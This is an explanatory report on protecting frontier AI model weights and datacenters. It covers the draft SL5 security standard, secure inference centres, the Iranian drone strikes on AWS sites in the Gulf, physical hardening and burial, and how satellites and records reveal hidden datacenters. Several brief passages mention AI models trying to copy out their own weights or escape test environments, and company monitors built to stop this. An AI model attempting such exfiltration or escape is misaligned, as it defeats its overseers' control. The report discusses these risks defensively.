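In 2026 the task force that Thiergart co-leads turned the benchmark into specific requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft, version 0.1, with contributions from security staff at frontier developers, government specialists and datacenter operators. It concentrates on what a company has to plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes. The aim is for a developer to be able to switch to SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft supplements SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls, so that a company already using the catalogue can see what SL5 adds.

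The design is an isolated network with smaller, stricter zones inside it. The outer network is for developing, training and internally running the most sensitive models. It can join buildings in different cities through encrypted links, and each link has two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The inner zones, called Weight Enclaves, contain the systems with direct access to the weights. Each enclave must fit inside one facility and can run only tested, cryptographically signed code. Many researchers normally write and try out code interactively, which they cannot do in an enclave.

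Everything that leaves an enclave passes through hardware that caps the rate. Thiergart and colleagues leave the cap to each company, but it could become a serious constraint. Their main use case is a developer whose AI models do most of the research and run their experiments outside the enclave. At 50 tokens per second for each AI agent, the 16,000 tokens per second in the example above would supply only about 320 agents.

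The draft suggests that the company could save capacity by stripping out the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or by sending out only a plan for an experiment and letting weaker models carry it out. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs researchers need. Larger models would therefore be easier to protect this way.

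The buildings follow US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold highly classified information. Any computer that can reach protected information, even one in a remote office, has to be in such a room. The rooms have interlocking doors and normally no windows, and nobody may bring in a wireless device, camera or microphone. Two authorised people have to be present at all times, and visitors need a continuous escort. The rules also call for shielding against electronic eavesdropping.

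Staff are divided into five sensitivity levels. People at the lowest level pass basic checks and sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. Those at the third level and above must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and from the fourth level they must also report travel. The fifth level is for custodians of the weights, and at least one custodian must help authorise any operation on them. The company screens everyone again every 13 to 18 months, with the highest levels screened most often. But a private company cannot investigate people as deeply as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that its vetting would be enough against a top-priority state operation.

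The chips that manufacturers sell don't meet all the requirements for protecting weights. A chip has to control access to its own memory, encrypt its traffic with other chips, resist physical tampering and refuse unsigned code. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor for memory isolation, and that commercial suppliers don't plan for physical attacks. Even a chip that runs only approved operations could leak data if an attacker combined those operations in an unapproved way. Chip designers have to build in most of these protections before production, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to negotiate with suppliers years earlier.

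The draft has several gaps:

- It does not cover serving models to the public, because the network has no outside connections.
- It has no measures specific to an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out, although many of the defences against spies would also help there.
- It requires companies to screen incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.
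- It leaves many routine security controls to existing government standards.

The largest unresolved problem is training one model across several sites, which depends on the sites exchanging large weight updates often. The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves, so anything above the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that couriers could carry updates once a day for some kinds of training, but accept that the rule might make distributed training impossible. They have asked for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough.

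### Why a finished model is easier to protect

Training is difficult to secure because the weights change constantly, researchers revise the software, huge quantities of outside data have to come in, and engineers need to examine runs that go wrong. Once training ends, the weights are fixed. During inference, when the model is in use, the machines need only take in questions and send out answers, and nobody has to handle the weights file.

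RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings designed from the start to run trained models at SL5. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them with data diodes, and uses formally verified protocols, which engineers have mathematically proved correct. Such proofs are practical only for fairly simple components, so the design leaves out every feature the building does not need, from the overall concept down to the circuits.

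This simplicity makes the buildings inconvenient, with limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on who can enter. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. In 2025 Thiergart had listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all under SL5. RAND's researchers think it can for a small group of customers who will accept these limits.

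They also conclude that operators can build such centres today with proven technology. But they recommend detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so this judgement is based on the parts rather than on tests of a complete building. A more basic limit is that every model these centres run has already existed in the cluster that trained it, where a thief could steal it instead. The centres would be most useful to a government that wants to run a model on its own premises without giving thieves another easy target.

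### The cost in money, time and research

Thiergart and colleagues give no price for SL5. Brundage argues that the slowdown in research would matter more than the money. Restricting access to the weights limits what some staff can contribute, and dividing knowledge into compartments means fewer people look at each problem. Brundage thinks no company could accept a measure that halved the speed of its research, because each leading developer was only a few months ahead of its closest rival. Researchers who find the rules unbearable can also leave for a competitor.

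Thiergart thinks the usual methods of secret government programmes would not work here. US security clearances take too long, and many of the technical staff are not American citizens. Compartments as strict as those in most secret programmes would reduce productivity too much, and few engineers would move to the desert to work beside a datacenter. The draft standard reflects these objections. It replaces government clearances with private vetting and lets engineers in secure rooms in San Francisco work over encrypted links to chips elsewhere. Remote access weakens the defence somewhat, since the task force itself doubts whether long links can withstand an attack by a state.

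In May 2025 Thiergart said that the industry needed to build SL5 infrastructure within one or two years, and that it was probably about three years late. The draft's target of 2028 or 2029 is later than that. The deadline depends partly on construction schedules. IAPS points out that security is simpler and cheaper to build in from the start than to add later, so the datacenters companies are designing now will affect how well they can protect weights for years.

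Anthropic is the clearest public example of a developer delaying a model to improve security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees away from the teams that advance its models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Starting in April, it had already moved about 150 product engineers to security work (Fortune, 2026).

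Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. Both can be right, since a company can lose customers to a rival's newer model without losing much research time. Neither figure measures the delay from security work alone, because Anthropic also spent those weeks on alignment.

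### What companies do and what the government asks of them

Thiergart guessed in 2025 that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3. Companies have since disclosed some improvements. Fortune reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic also built a tool that stops a model's task if the model seems to be trying to escape its test environment. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its security staff within 30 minutes of worrying model activity, and pauses the activity if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. These measures resemble parts of the higher levels, but blocking traffic by default is weaker than a physical cap, because an attacker with enough control might change the setting.

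Anthropic's delay is evidence that its security fell short, since Amodei wrote that training the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company then had. The task force's target date also suggests that its members did not expect any developer to reach SL5 before 2028.

Companies have weak incentives to go further on their own. IAPS argues that they will underinvest in security because much of the harm from a theft would fall on national security and on other companies. Brundage adds that a company may face no consequences if the public never finds out about a theft. According to IAPS, OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government.

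No federal law requires frontier developers to reach a particular security level. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, requires large developers to publish their approach to securing unreleased weights, but lets them choose the level. NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* for comment in July 2026, which analyses threats and offers basic recommendations. General security standards do not fill the gap. The Foundation for American Innovation has examined where they fall short for datacenters that a single company owns and uses to train frontier models.

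AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to Anthropic's decision to give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee. In December Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Auditors may expose weak security, but they need an agreed standard to judge it against.

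Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei has asked Congress to block companies from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security have improved to match.

Experts outside the companies also see a role for government. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank security priorities. The leaders ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI first, confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Their choice of deterrence as the first priority suggests that they do not expect technical defences to be enough. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments, although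 the experts supplied the scores.

### Whether any defence can stop a determined state

Sceptics point out that Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government's personnel office, and that foreign states have broken into many other systems that governments tried hard to protect. An attacker needs to succeed only once and can choose among many ways in. Weights are particularly hard to protect because their owner has to use them all the time, on complex equipment from many suppliers.

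Some critics who have worked in high-security organisations agree that measures such as full isolation and strict supplier checks are necessary, but expect companies to refuse them. In their experience, an organisation that finds a requirement too painful adopts a much weaker one and treats it as equivalent. A company that adopted them all might fall so far behind that it was replaced by a less careful rival, whose weights would then be the ones worth stealing. These critics would put more effort into limiting the damage after a theft.

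Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, accepts most of this but thinks weights are a good place to make an exception. Brundage thinks companies should share the cost of protecting the weights of the few most important models, and should not try to protect every secret to the highest standard. Nuclear weapons show that governments can keep something secure and still ready for use, and the private keys behind secure websites show that people can protect a secret that billions rely on every day. Most breaches involve faulty software or deceived employees, and well-designed hardware could make stealing weights more like breaking into a deep vault.

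The comparison with private keys is only partly reassuring. A key can stay inside a small device that does one simple job, while a frontier model runs on many thousands of chips at once. The size of the weights makes them harder to copy out of the datacenter, but it also means the defender must secure far more equipment.

Brundage considers security successful if stealing a model costs more than building an equivalent one. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million training GPT-4, so by this test the model was already safe from an SL5-class operation costing up to $1 billion, but not from a routine state operation costing up to $10 million. As training becomes more expensive, the owner has to keep raising the cost of theft. The test also assumes that the thief could build the model instead. A state with too few chips for training might still have enough to run a stolen model, and would pay much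 more to steal one.

Some supporters of SL5 define its goal as an 80 to 90 per cent chance that one of a leading state's highest-priority cyber operations would fail to steal the weights over two years, by which time the weights would be much less valuable. Sceptics doubt that anyone could achieve even this for a file in constant use. Nobody has the evidence to settle the matter, because no company has tested an SL5 facility against a real attack. Some supporters also expect states to make larger efforts than SL5 assumes once AI systems greatly accelerate AI research.

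Even if every developer met the goal, a state could target more than one of them. If five developers had comparable models and a state mounted a separate top-priority operation against each, its chance of at least one success would be 41 to 67 per cent, assuming the attempts were independent. Five such operations would use up most or all of what a leading cyber power can mount in a year. The state would need fewer attempts if one company had much weaker security than the others. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so that company's weights would be almost as valuable as the best-protected ones.

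## Hardening datacenters against sabotage and attack

An attacker can stop a datacenter without entering it, because the chips shut down if they lose power or cooling. Analysts writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, point out that datacenters depend on local power, water and data lines, which an enemy can attack separately.

### Why AI datacenters are fragile

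High-voltage lines carry electricity to a large datacenter, where transformers at a substation reduce the voltage. Batteries and diesel generators take over if the supply fails. Pumps carry heat from the chips to cooling towers or large fans, which release it into the air. Most of this machinery is outdoors because it needs fresh air or gives off heat. The chips cost far more and sit behind walls, but they cannot run without the equipment outside.

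A rack (a cabinet of servers) full of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack of conventional servers draws 5 to 15. An AI datacenter therefore needs much more power and cooling equipment for its size than a conventional one, and its chips overheat sooner if the cooling fails.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concludes that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion datacenter out of action for more than six months. Harris and Harris, who run Gladstone AI, an American firm that advises on AI and national security, toured a datacenter containing AI clusters in November 2024, accompanied by former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. One operator estimated that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security thought repairs would take a year, or at least six months.

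If a $2 billion datacenter loses its value evenly over five years, six idle months cost the owner about $200 million, more than 6,000 times what the attacker spent. Outsiders cannot check whether the attack would work, because Harris and Harris withheld the component and the method for security reasons. Their estimate also depends on one visit and a few people's judgement. The long repair time is easier to believe, since many critical components are on back-order for years. The US government could use special powers to shorten the wait, but China makes many of these parts and might slow deliveries during an AI race.

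An attacker can also tamper with equipment before it arrives. Harris and Harris say that most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that could serve as back doors. They also worry about the small controller on each server's main board, which monitors temperature and voltage and keeps running when the server is off. The Taiwanese company ASPEED makes about 70 per cent of these controllers. Fences and concrete don't stop this kind of sabotage, and owners can prevent it only by controlling their suppliers.

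### The strikes on Gulf datacenters

In 2026 Iran became the first state known to have attacked a large American cloud company's datacenters in a war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. 404 Media reported that objects hit an Amazon Web Services datacenter in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March and started a fire. The fire department cut the power to the site and its generators, and about 60 cloud services failed.

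According to AWS status updates reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), drones directly struck two AWS facilities in the UAE, and another drone landed close to a third facility, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from fire suppression caused more damage. AWS at first expected the Bahrain repairs to take at least a day.

Recovery took months. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain datacenters again in late March, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026), and in April the whole Bahrain operation went offline. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported in May that full recovery could take nearly half a year. One site had lost 14 racks of servers outright, a small number for a cloud datacenter, but flooding and cooling failures had affected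 other equipment. AWS waived its March charges in the region, worth about $150 million.

In July Iran claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover any data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three groups of UAE datacenters. AWS gave no date for restoring service and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027 (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Services there had been down or badly impaired for more than six months.

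Most customers had moved elsewhere by then. Careem, a Dubai-based company, moved its operations to other AWS regions overnight. Others waited too long to move. In May the status log *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) from MongoDB, a database company that runs on AWS, warned that its customers' systems in Bahrain could neither operate nor move to another region.

These were general cloud datacenters rather than AI training sites, and AWS was trying to repair them during a war, so the outage is a poor guide to how quickly a company could recover from a single act of sabotage in peacetime. It does show that an attacker can disable a site for months without destroying most of its computers.

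The evidence that Iran hit an Oracle datacenter is much weaker. In early April Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck one in Dubai, but the city's government quickly denied it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*. Two days later, officials said debris from an intercepted projectile had fallen on Oracle's building in Dubai Internet City, a business district. The debris caused no fire, injuries or significant structural damage, according to News Arena India (2026). The Modern War Institute's analysts nevertheless count this as damage to an Oracle datacenter, and also report that Iran declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets.

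### Why the backup zones failed together

AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate datacenters, or groups of them, that back each other up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that these zones protect against local failures such as a fire or power cut. If each of three zones had a 1 per cent chance of a long failure in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing two or more that year would be about 0.03 per cent.

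An attacker whose drones can reach one zone can usually reach its neighbours and has a reason to attack them all, so strikes on different zones are not independent events. The first strikes impaired two of AWS's three UAE zones at once. The third kept running, but some of its services failed because they depended on systems in the other two. In Bahrain the damage eventually spread over several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its backup services to withstand, as the company acknowledged in InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Customers with copies in another country lost far less, which is an argument for spreading sites much farther apart.

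### Fences, air defence, spare parts and concrete

The UAE is considering a range of ways to harden its largest AI project, a five-gigawatt campus that it planned with American companies. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six people familiar with the plans, describes interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling. Planners may also put some buildings underground and spread the campus over several sites. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would cost or delay the project. G42, the Emirati company leading it, said work was progressing as planned.

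Perimeter security, such as fences, guards and motion detectors, is usually the cheapest kind of hardening. It helps against people who want to plant explosives, cut cables or damage equipment by hand. Harris and Harris were told that simple, cheap additions could block the least expensive versions of the attack their team devised, so operators can fix at least some weaknesses at existing sites. But a security consultant told Semafor that perimeter measures do not necessarily protect against airstrikes.

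Jammers and interceptors are meant to stop drones and some missiles. Jamming works poorly against a drone that does not need a radio link or satellite navigation. An interceptor missile can cost far more than the drone it destroys, so a patient attacker can exhaust the defender's supply. Interceptions also drop debris, as the Oracle incident showed, and an outdoor transformer is more vulnerable to debris than an office façade. The cost of defending a datacenter depends heavily on whether the state already defends the area. The first part of the UAE campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which could help with air defence, but Iran has repeatedly targeted American bases in the Gulf, including this one.

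Spare parts can greatly shorten the outage after an attack, though they can't prevent one. An operator with a spare transformer has to wait only for installation, not the months or years a manufacturer needs to build a new one. Spares are most useful against small acts of sabotage like the one Harris and Harris describe, and of little use if the building burns down. Operators should store them away from the equipment they would replace. A stockpile takes years to build when manufacturers are behind on orders, and because large transformers are often made for a particular site, operators would have to standardise their designs first.

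Generating power on site protects a datacenter against attacks on transmission lines and the public grid. Diesel generators can cover an interruption for as long as the fuel lasts, while gas turbines could power a datacenter permanently. People deploying such turbines told Harris and Harris that a single site could have 3 to 5 gigawatts fairly quickly if the government waived environmental rules. But manufacturers have sold out of turbines, and a gas plant of several hundred megawatts currently takes five to seven years to set up. On-site gas power would also depend on a pipeline, which an attacker could cut. On-site power would not have kept the burning AWS site running, because firefighters shut off its generators too.

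Reinforced walls and roofs protect against fragments, small warheads and near misses like the one in Bahrain. Dividing the building into separate halls can limit the spread of fire and water. Outdoor equipment needs its own shelters, with openings for air. Concrete offers much less protection against an accurate heavy missile. American missile silos became vulnerable in the same way as Soviet missiles grew more accurate, and a datacenter is larger and softer than a silo. The UAE's planners expect to modify the part of the campus already under construction, which suggests that operators can add some of this protection after building has begun.

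Harris and Harris accept that perfect security is impossible. They want defences strong enough that a successful attack would reveal who was responsible, so that the owner's government could credibly threaten retaliation. Even modest hardening is useful by this standard, because a government may be willing to damage a transformer if it can deny doing so, but much less willing to fire missiles at another major power. Analysts at the Modern War Institute similarly argue that American and Chinese datacenters have some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks because they are mostly within national borders.

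### The argument against burial

The most expensive option is to put the datacenter underground. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that this would not protect a state's bid for AI dominance. Their argument supports Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposed arrangement in which states hold back because rivals could sabotage their projects. They begin with the claim that nobody can currently defend a datacenter above ground from hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. They then give several reasons why burial would fail:

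- Construction would take three to five times as long as for a standard datacenter.
- The extra cost would divert money from chips and bring the total to several hundred billion dollars.
- Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be much harder than cooling a small bunker.
- The owner would struggle to expand the site if it needed ten times as many chips.
- Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and insiders and hackers would remain a threat afterwards.

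They add that rivals could threaten other assets to stop the project before it began. No way of protecting a datacenter, including burial, can prevent that.

The claim about hypersonic missiles matters mainly in a conflict between major powers. Iran disabled AWS datacenters with drones, and a much cheaper shelter might have worked against those. A state that fears covert sabotage more than an open missile strike has little reason to start by burying its datacenters.

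### What existing underground datacenters can show

Almost all existing underground datacenters occupy spaces that somebody else dug. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes Pionen, which the Swedish internet provider Bahnhof runs about 100 feet below Stockholm in a civil defence bunker built in 1943. Bahnhof is converting another wartime bunker, in Gothenburg. The best-known American example is in a former limestone mine in Boyers, Pennsylvania, where the storage company Iron Mountain rents out 330,000 square feet of datacenter space, according to Semafor.

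If each rack takes up 50 square feet, including the aisles, the Boyers mine has room for roughly 6,600 racks. Conventional servers, at 5 to 15 kilowatts per rack, would use 33 to 99 megawatts, less than a tenth of the 1,000 megawatts that the first phase of the UAE campus will need. The same number of AI racks at 100 kilowatts each would use 660 megawatts. A large mine could therefore have nearly enough floor for a gigawatt of AI chips, though power and cooling equipment would need additional space. Electricity and heat are more likely than floor space to limit how many chips it could hold.

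Hendrycks and colleagues say a buried datacenter would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. Harris and Harris say an ordinary datacenter can take well over a year. If it takes 18 months, a buried one would take four and a half to seven and a half years. Hendrycks and colleagues give no calculation for their multiplier, but large excavations can be slow. Dinorwig, a hydroelectric station of about 1.7 gigawatts inside a Welsh mountain, took roughly ten years to build, although it also needed long water tunnels. Reusing a mine or bunker would avoid much of the digging, but nobody has done so at the scale of a frontier training site. The delay is the strongest part of the argument against burying datacenters, because chips and models can become outdated within a few years.

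The cost estimate of several hundred billion dollars is less persuasive, because much of that would be the price of a very large cluster anywhere. The first gigawatt of the UAE campus is expected to cost $30 billion, so five gigawatts at that rate would cost $150 billion above ground. If the building, power and cooling account for a third of the $30 billion, and burial triples their cost, the total would be $50 billion per gigawatt, and a fixed budget would buy 40 per cent less computing capacity. A government that feared losing the whole site might accept that reduction, even if a company racing its competitors did not.

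Prices for small bunkers are little help in estimating the cost of hardening a frontier datacenter. Survival Condo, a Kansas company, told Semafor that it had quoted $45 million to $64 million for bunkers combining datacenter space with living quarters. The builders Semafor interviewed cited no completed projects.

Caves are naturally cool, and the Boyers mine stays at 53 to 55 degrees Fahrenheit. This helps with documents and modest numbers of servers, but a datacenter turns almost all of its electricity into heat, and rock conducts heat too slowly to absorb the output of a large AI cluster. Removing one gigawatt with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius would require pumping about 24 tonnes of water every second. Engineers run more than a gigawatt of generating equipment inside a mountain at Dinorwig, but generators lose only a small part of their power as heat.

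Engineers could handle that much water with a large river, a deep lake or the sea nearby. Elsewhere they would need cooling towers on the surface, and an enemy could attack the towers or the power lines. Burial would then protect the chips but might not keep them running. That protection would still be useful, because replacing a cooling tower is much quicker and cheaper than replacing a gigawatt's worth of chips, especially if the operator has spares.

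**Expansion.** Operators can increase a site's computing capacity without enlarging its halls by installing newer chips, but these use far more power per rack. The extra electricity and cooling are harder to add underground. A large mine may have unused space, but a purpose-built cavern probably would not. A tenfold expansion would also be difficult above ground, because operators would need several more gigawatts of power. Difficulty expanding is a serious problem for training, which has needed ever larger clusters, but less so for a site that runs finished models for a fixed group of users.

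A rival would have years to tamper with equipment, recruit construction workers or attack the site before it was finished. Commercial bunkers don't show whether a site could be completed despite such interference, since no state is known to have tried to stop their construction. Natanz is a better precedent for the threat after construction, because malicious software damaged centrifuges there even though the main enrichment halls were underground.

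Burial is a poor choice for the largest training clusters because it causes delay and they would still need cooling at the surface, at least for a developer that expects the decisive period to come within a few years. These objections are much weaker for smaller sites. A conventional datacenter may need only about 20 megawatts, and a backup copy of the weights needs a few racks at most. Existing bunkers can hold facilities of that size. The UAE's planners seem to have drawn a similar distinction, since they are considering mountain sites only for the country's most sensitive data, such as military data.

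A missile can damage even a deep bunker. Survival Condo's designs are 200 feet deep with concrete walls nine feet thick, similar to the silos for early American Atlas missiles. A physicist told Semafor that a missile landing within about 1,000 feet would still damage such a bunker.

### Emissions and neighbours

Some weaknesses in a datacenter help thieves more than saboteurs, but the owner has to deal with them while designing the building. Computers leak sound, vibration and electromagnetic signals. Security agencies call such leaks, and the defences against them, TEMPEST. A common argument is that these signals carry too little data to reveal a whole set of weights, though they might reveal the keys that decrypt it. Harris and Harris think some states might be able to extract weights directly under certain conditions. They redacted most of their reasoning, but they report seeing a demonstration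 in which hackers worked out the structure of a small model from its hardware's power use. Copying the terabytes of weights in a frontier model would be much harder.

The standard defences against eavesdropping include metal shielding around sensitive rooms, fibre-optic cables in place of copper ones, minimum distances between ventilation ducts and sensitive equipment, and a guarded area wide enough to keep listeners away. Harris and Harris conclude that owners cannot add adequate protection to a finished building, and several of the experts they interviewed thought that reaching SL5 would almost certainly require new datacenters. Harris and Harris do recommend trying out retrofits against physical attack. Rock and soil weaken radio signals, so an underground site would start with some protection, but its power cables could still leak information.

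Shielding is less useful if the attacker rents space in the same building. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, examine colocation, in which several companies lease racks in one datacenter and share its power, cooling and network connections. Such sites make up more than 90 per cent of public datacenters and hold about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. An American AI company's racks could be inches from those of a Chinese tenant that has to obey Beijing's intelligence laws, and landlords rarely disclose their other customers.

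A tenant or maintenance contractor with regular access could plant a listening device or replace a component with an altered one. Software flaws sometimes let one tenant see into another's systems, and a saboteur could disrupt several tenants at once through shared management or cooling systems. Shah and Feldman cite no case in which one tenant stole another's frontier model this way, so the risk is plausible but unproven. It is probably greatest for developers that rent extra capacity abroad, where datacenter space is scarce and American regulators have less power.

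A developer can avoid unknown neighbours by leasing a whole building, or reduce the risk with locked enclosures, vetted technicians and inspections of new hardware. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have limited where companies could store model weights and required them to keep the weights on separate servers from other companies' data. According to Shah and Feldman, the rule is now effectively dead, and in early 2026 the Trump administration shelved a separate plan to restrict the sale of Chinese equipment to American datacenters.

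Moving a datacenter underground does not by itself protect it from other tenants. Iron Mountain rents space in the Boyers mine to customers in finance, government and healthcare, so a developer that wanted protection from both missiles and other tenants would need its own bunker.

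## Hiding a datacenter

A state that wants to bomb or tamper with a rival's datacenter has to find it first. The owner can try to hide the datacenter's existence, as well as who uses it and for what. Companies often manage to conceal the user and purpose for a while, even when anyone can see the building from the road. Hiding the datacenter's existence is much harder, because it has to release its heat outdoors, where others may notice.

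### What gives a datacenter away

Cooling equipment is the clearest sign of a large AI datacenter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how this American nonprofit finds and measures such sites. In satellite images, analysts can recognise the equipment as rows of rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or the ground outside. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a resolution of 50 centimetres is enough to identify the main features of a large site, although the small fans on some chillers show up only at 30 centimetres or better. Anyone can buy commercial satellite images for between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and the country being photographed cannot prevent it. However, this sign is sometimes missing. A standard Amazon datacenter can house tens of thousands of the company's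 AI chips but has no obvious fans outside.

Infrared sensors can pick up the heat itself. Most buildings warm up and cool down over the day, but a datacenter may stay within a narrow temperature range because its chips run constantly. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellites could detect working datacenters this way within a year. But satellite images can be very coarse. Each pixel from the American satellite Landsat 8 covers 100 by 100 metres, so a building of 2,000 square metres, which could hold 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, would fill only a fifth of a pixel. Drones with thermal cameras produce much sharper images but have to fly close to the site.

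The electricity company can see how much power a datacenter uses. Unlike most businesses, a datacenter uses almost as much at night as during the day, although smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines look similar. A foreign government would have to hack the company or recruit somebody there to get the records, but it can still look from above for substations, power lines and rows of backup generators. Generating power on site avoids the electricity company but adds turbines with visible exhaust stacks. In spring 2025, aerial photographs from a flight commissioned to check the site showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus datacenter in Memphis, which had permission for 15.

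Construction takes months or years and changes a large area of land. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at a resolution of ten metres, can show cleared ground and new buildings. Higher-resolution images taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of computers the building will hold. But early construction doesn't reveal much about a site's purpose. FAS found an image from May 2024 of two fenced construction yards at the site of a datacenter in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, five months before the developer announced the project, but nothing in the image showed what the developer was planning. FAS concludes that satellite images are good for tracking known sites but poor for finding new ones.

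In much of the United States, anyone can read a datacenter's permits online. Datacenters normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. It may also include the address, the owner and blueprints. Other countries publish less, but datacenter plans there can still be uncovered. Bloomberg used investment documents, tenders and filings to trace Chinese plans for 39 datacenters with about 115,000 Nvidia chips that American rules barred from sale to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*.

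Chip purchases leave records with manufacturers, resellers and customs offices, which investigators can study from anywhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. This identifies the owner but not the building. Smuggling also makes chips harder to trace. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100). The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Smuggling can still show up in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and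 colleagues, 2025) adds that datacenters need many other specialised components, so their suppliers' records can also help expose a hidden site.

A spy or journalist can learn about a site from its staff and builders, but has to get close to them first. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a Chinese site of about one gigawatt that became public through people familiar with the project. DeepSeek has not confirmed the site, which might not start operating until late 2027 or early 2028. A smaller site needs fewer staff and builders, so fewer people could reveal it.

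Somebody close to a suspected site can also try to detect the vibration of its compressors and fans, or its electronic emissions. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country. Internet traffic is a weaker clue, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

### How Epoch AI measures a site

Epoch AI's researchers learn of most datacenters from company announcements, news reports and their own earlier work. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building datacenters in Mississippi, they searched satellite images of Madison County for newly cleared land. They confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana.

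Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate the power capacity of Stargate Abilene, a Texas datacenter that Oracle runs for OpenAI. The images show rows of chillers with 24 fans each. Epoch AI counted the chillers and estimated how much heat they can remove, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. A datacenter must remove about as much energy in heat as it uses in electricity, so the result is also an estimate of its power. Epoch AI then compared it with other evidence, such as the substations, the gas turbines and a report by the developer, Crusoe. Epoch AI's six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147.

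A building's power use indicates roughly how many chips it holds. For a site like this, Epoch AI normally assumes that the whole facility needs 1.4 times as much power as its computers, which leaves about 105 megawatts for the computers in each building. If they use Nvidia's B200 chips, each chip needs about 2.1 kilowatts, including almost 0.9 for the rest of the server and network. One building would therefore hold about 50,000 chips, equivalent to about 127,000 H100s. Eight such buildings would hold about a million H100-equivalents, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.02 million for the whole site.

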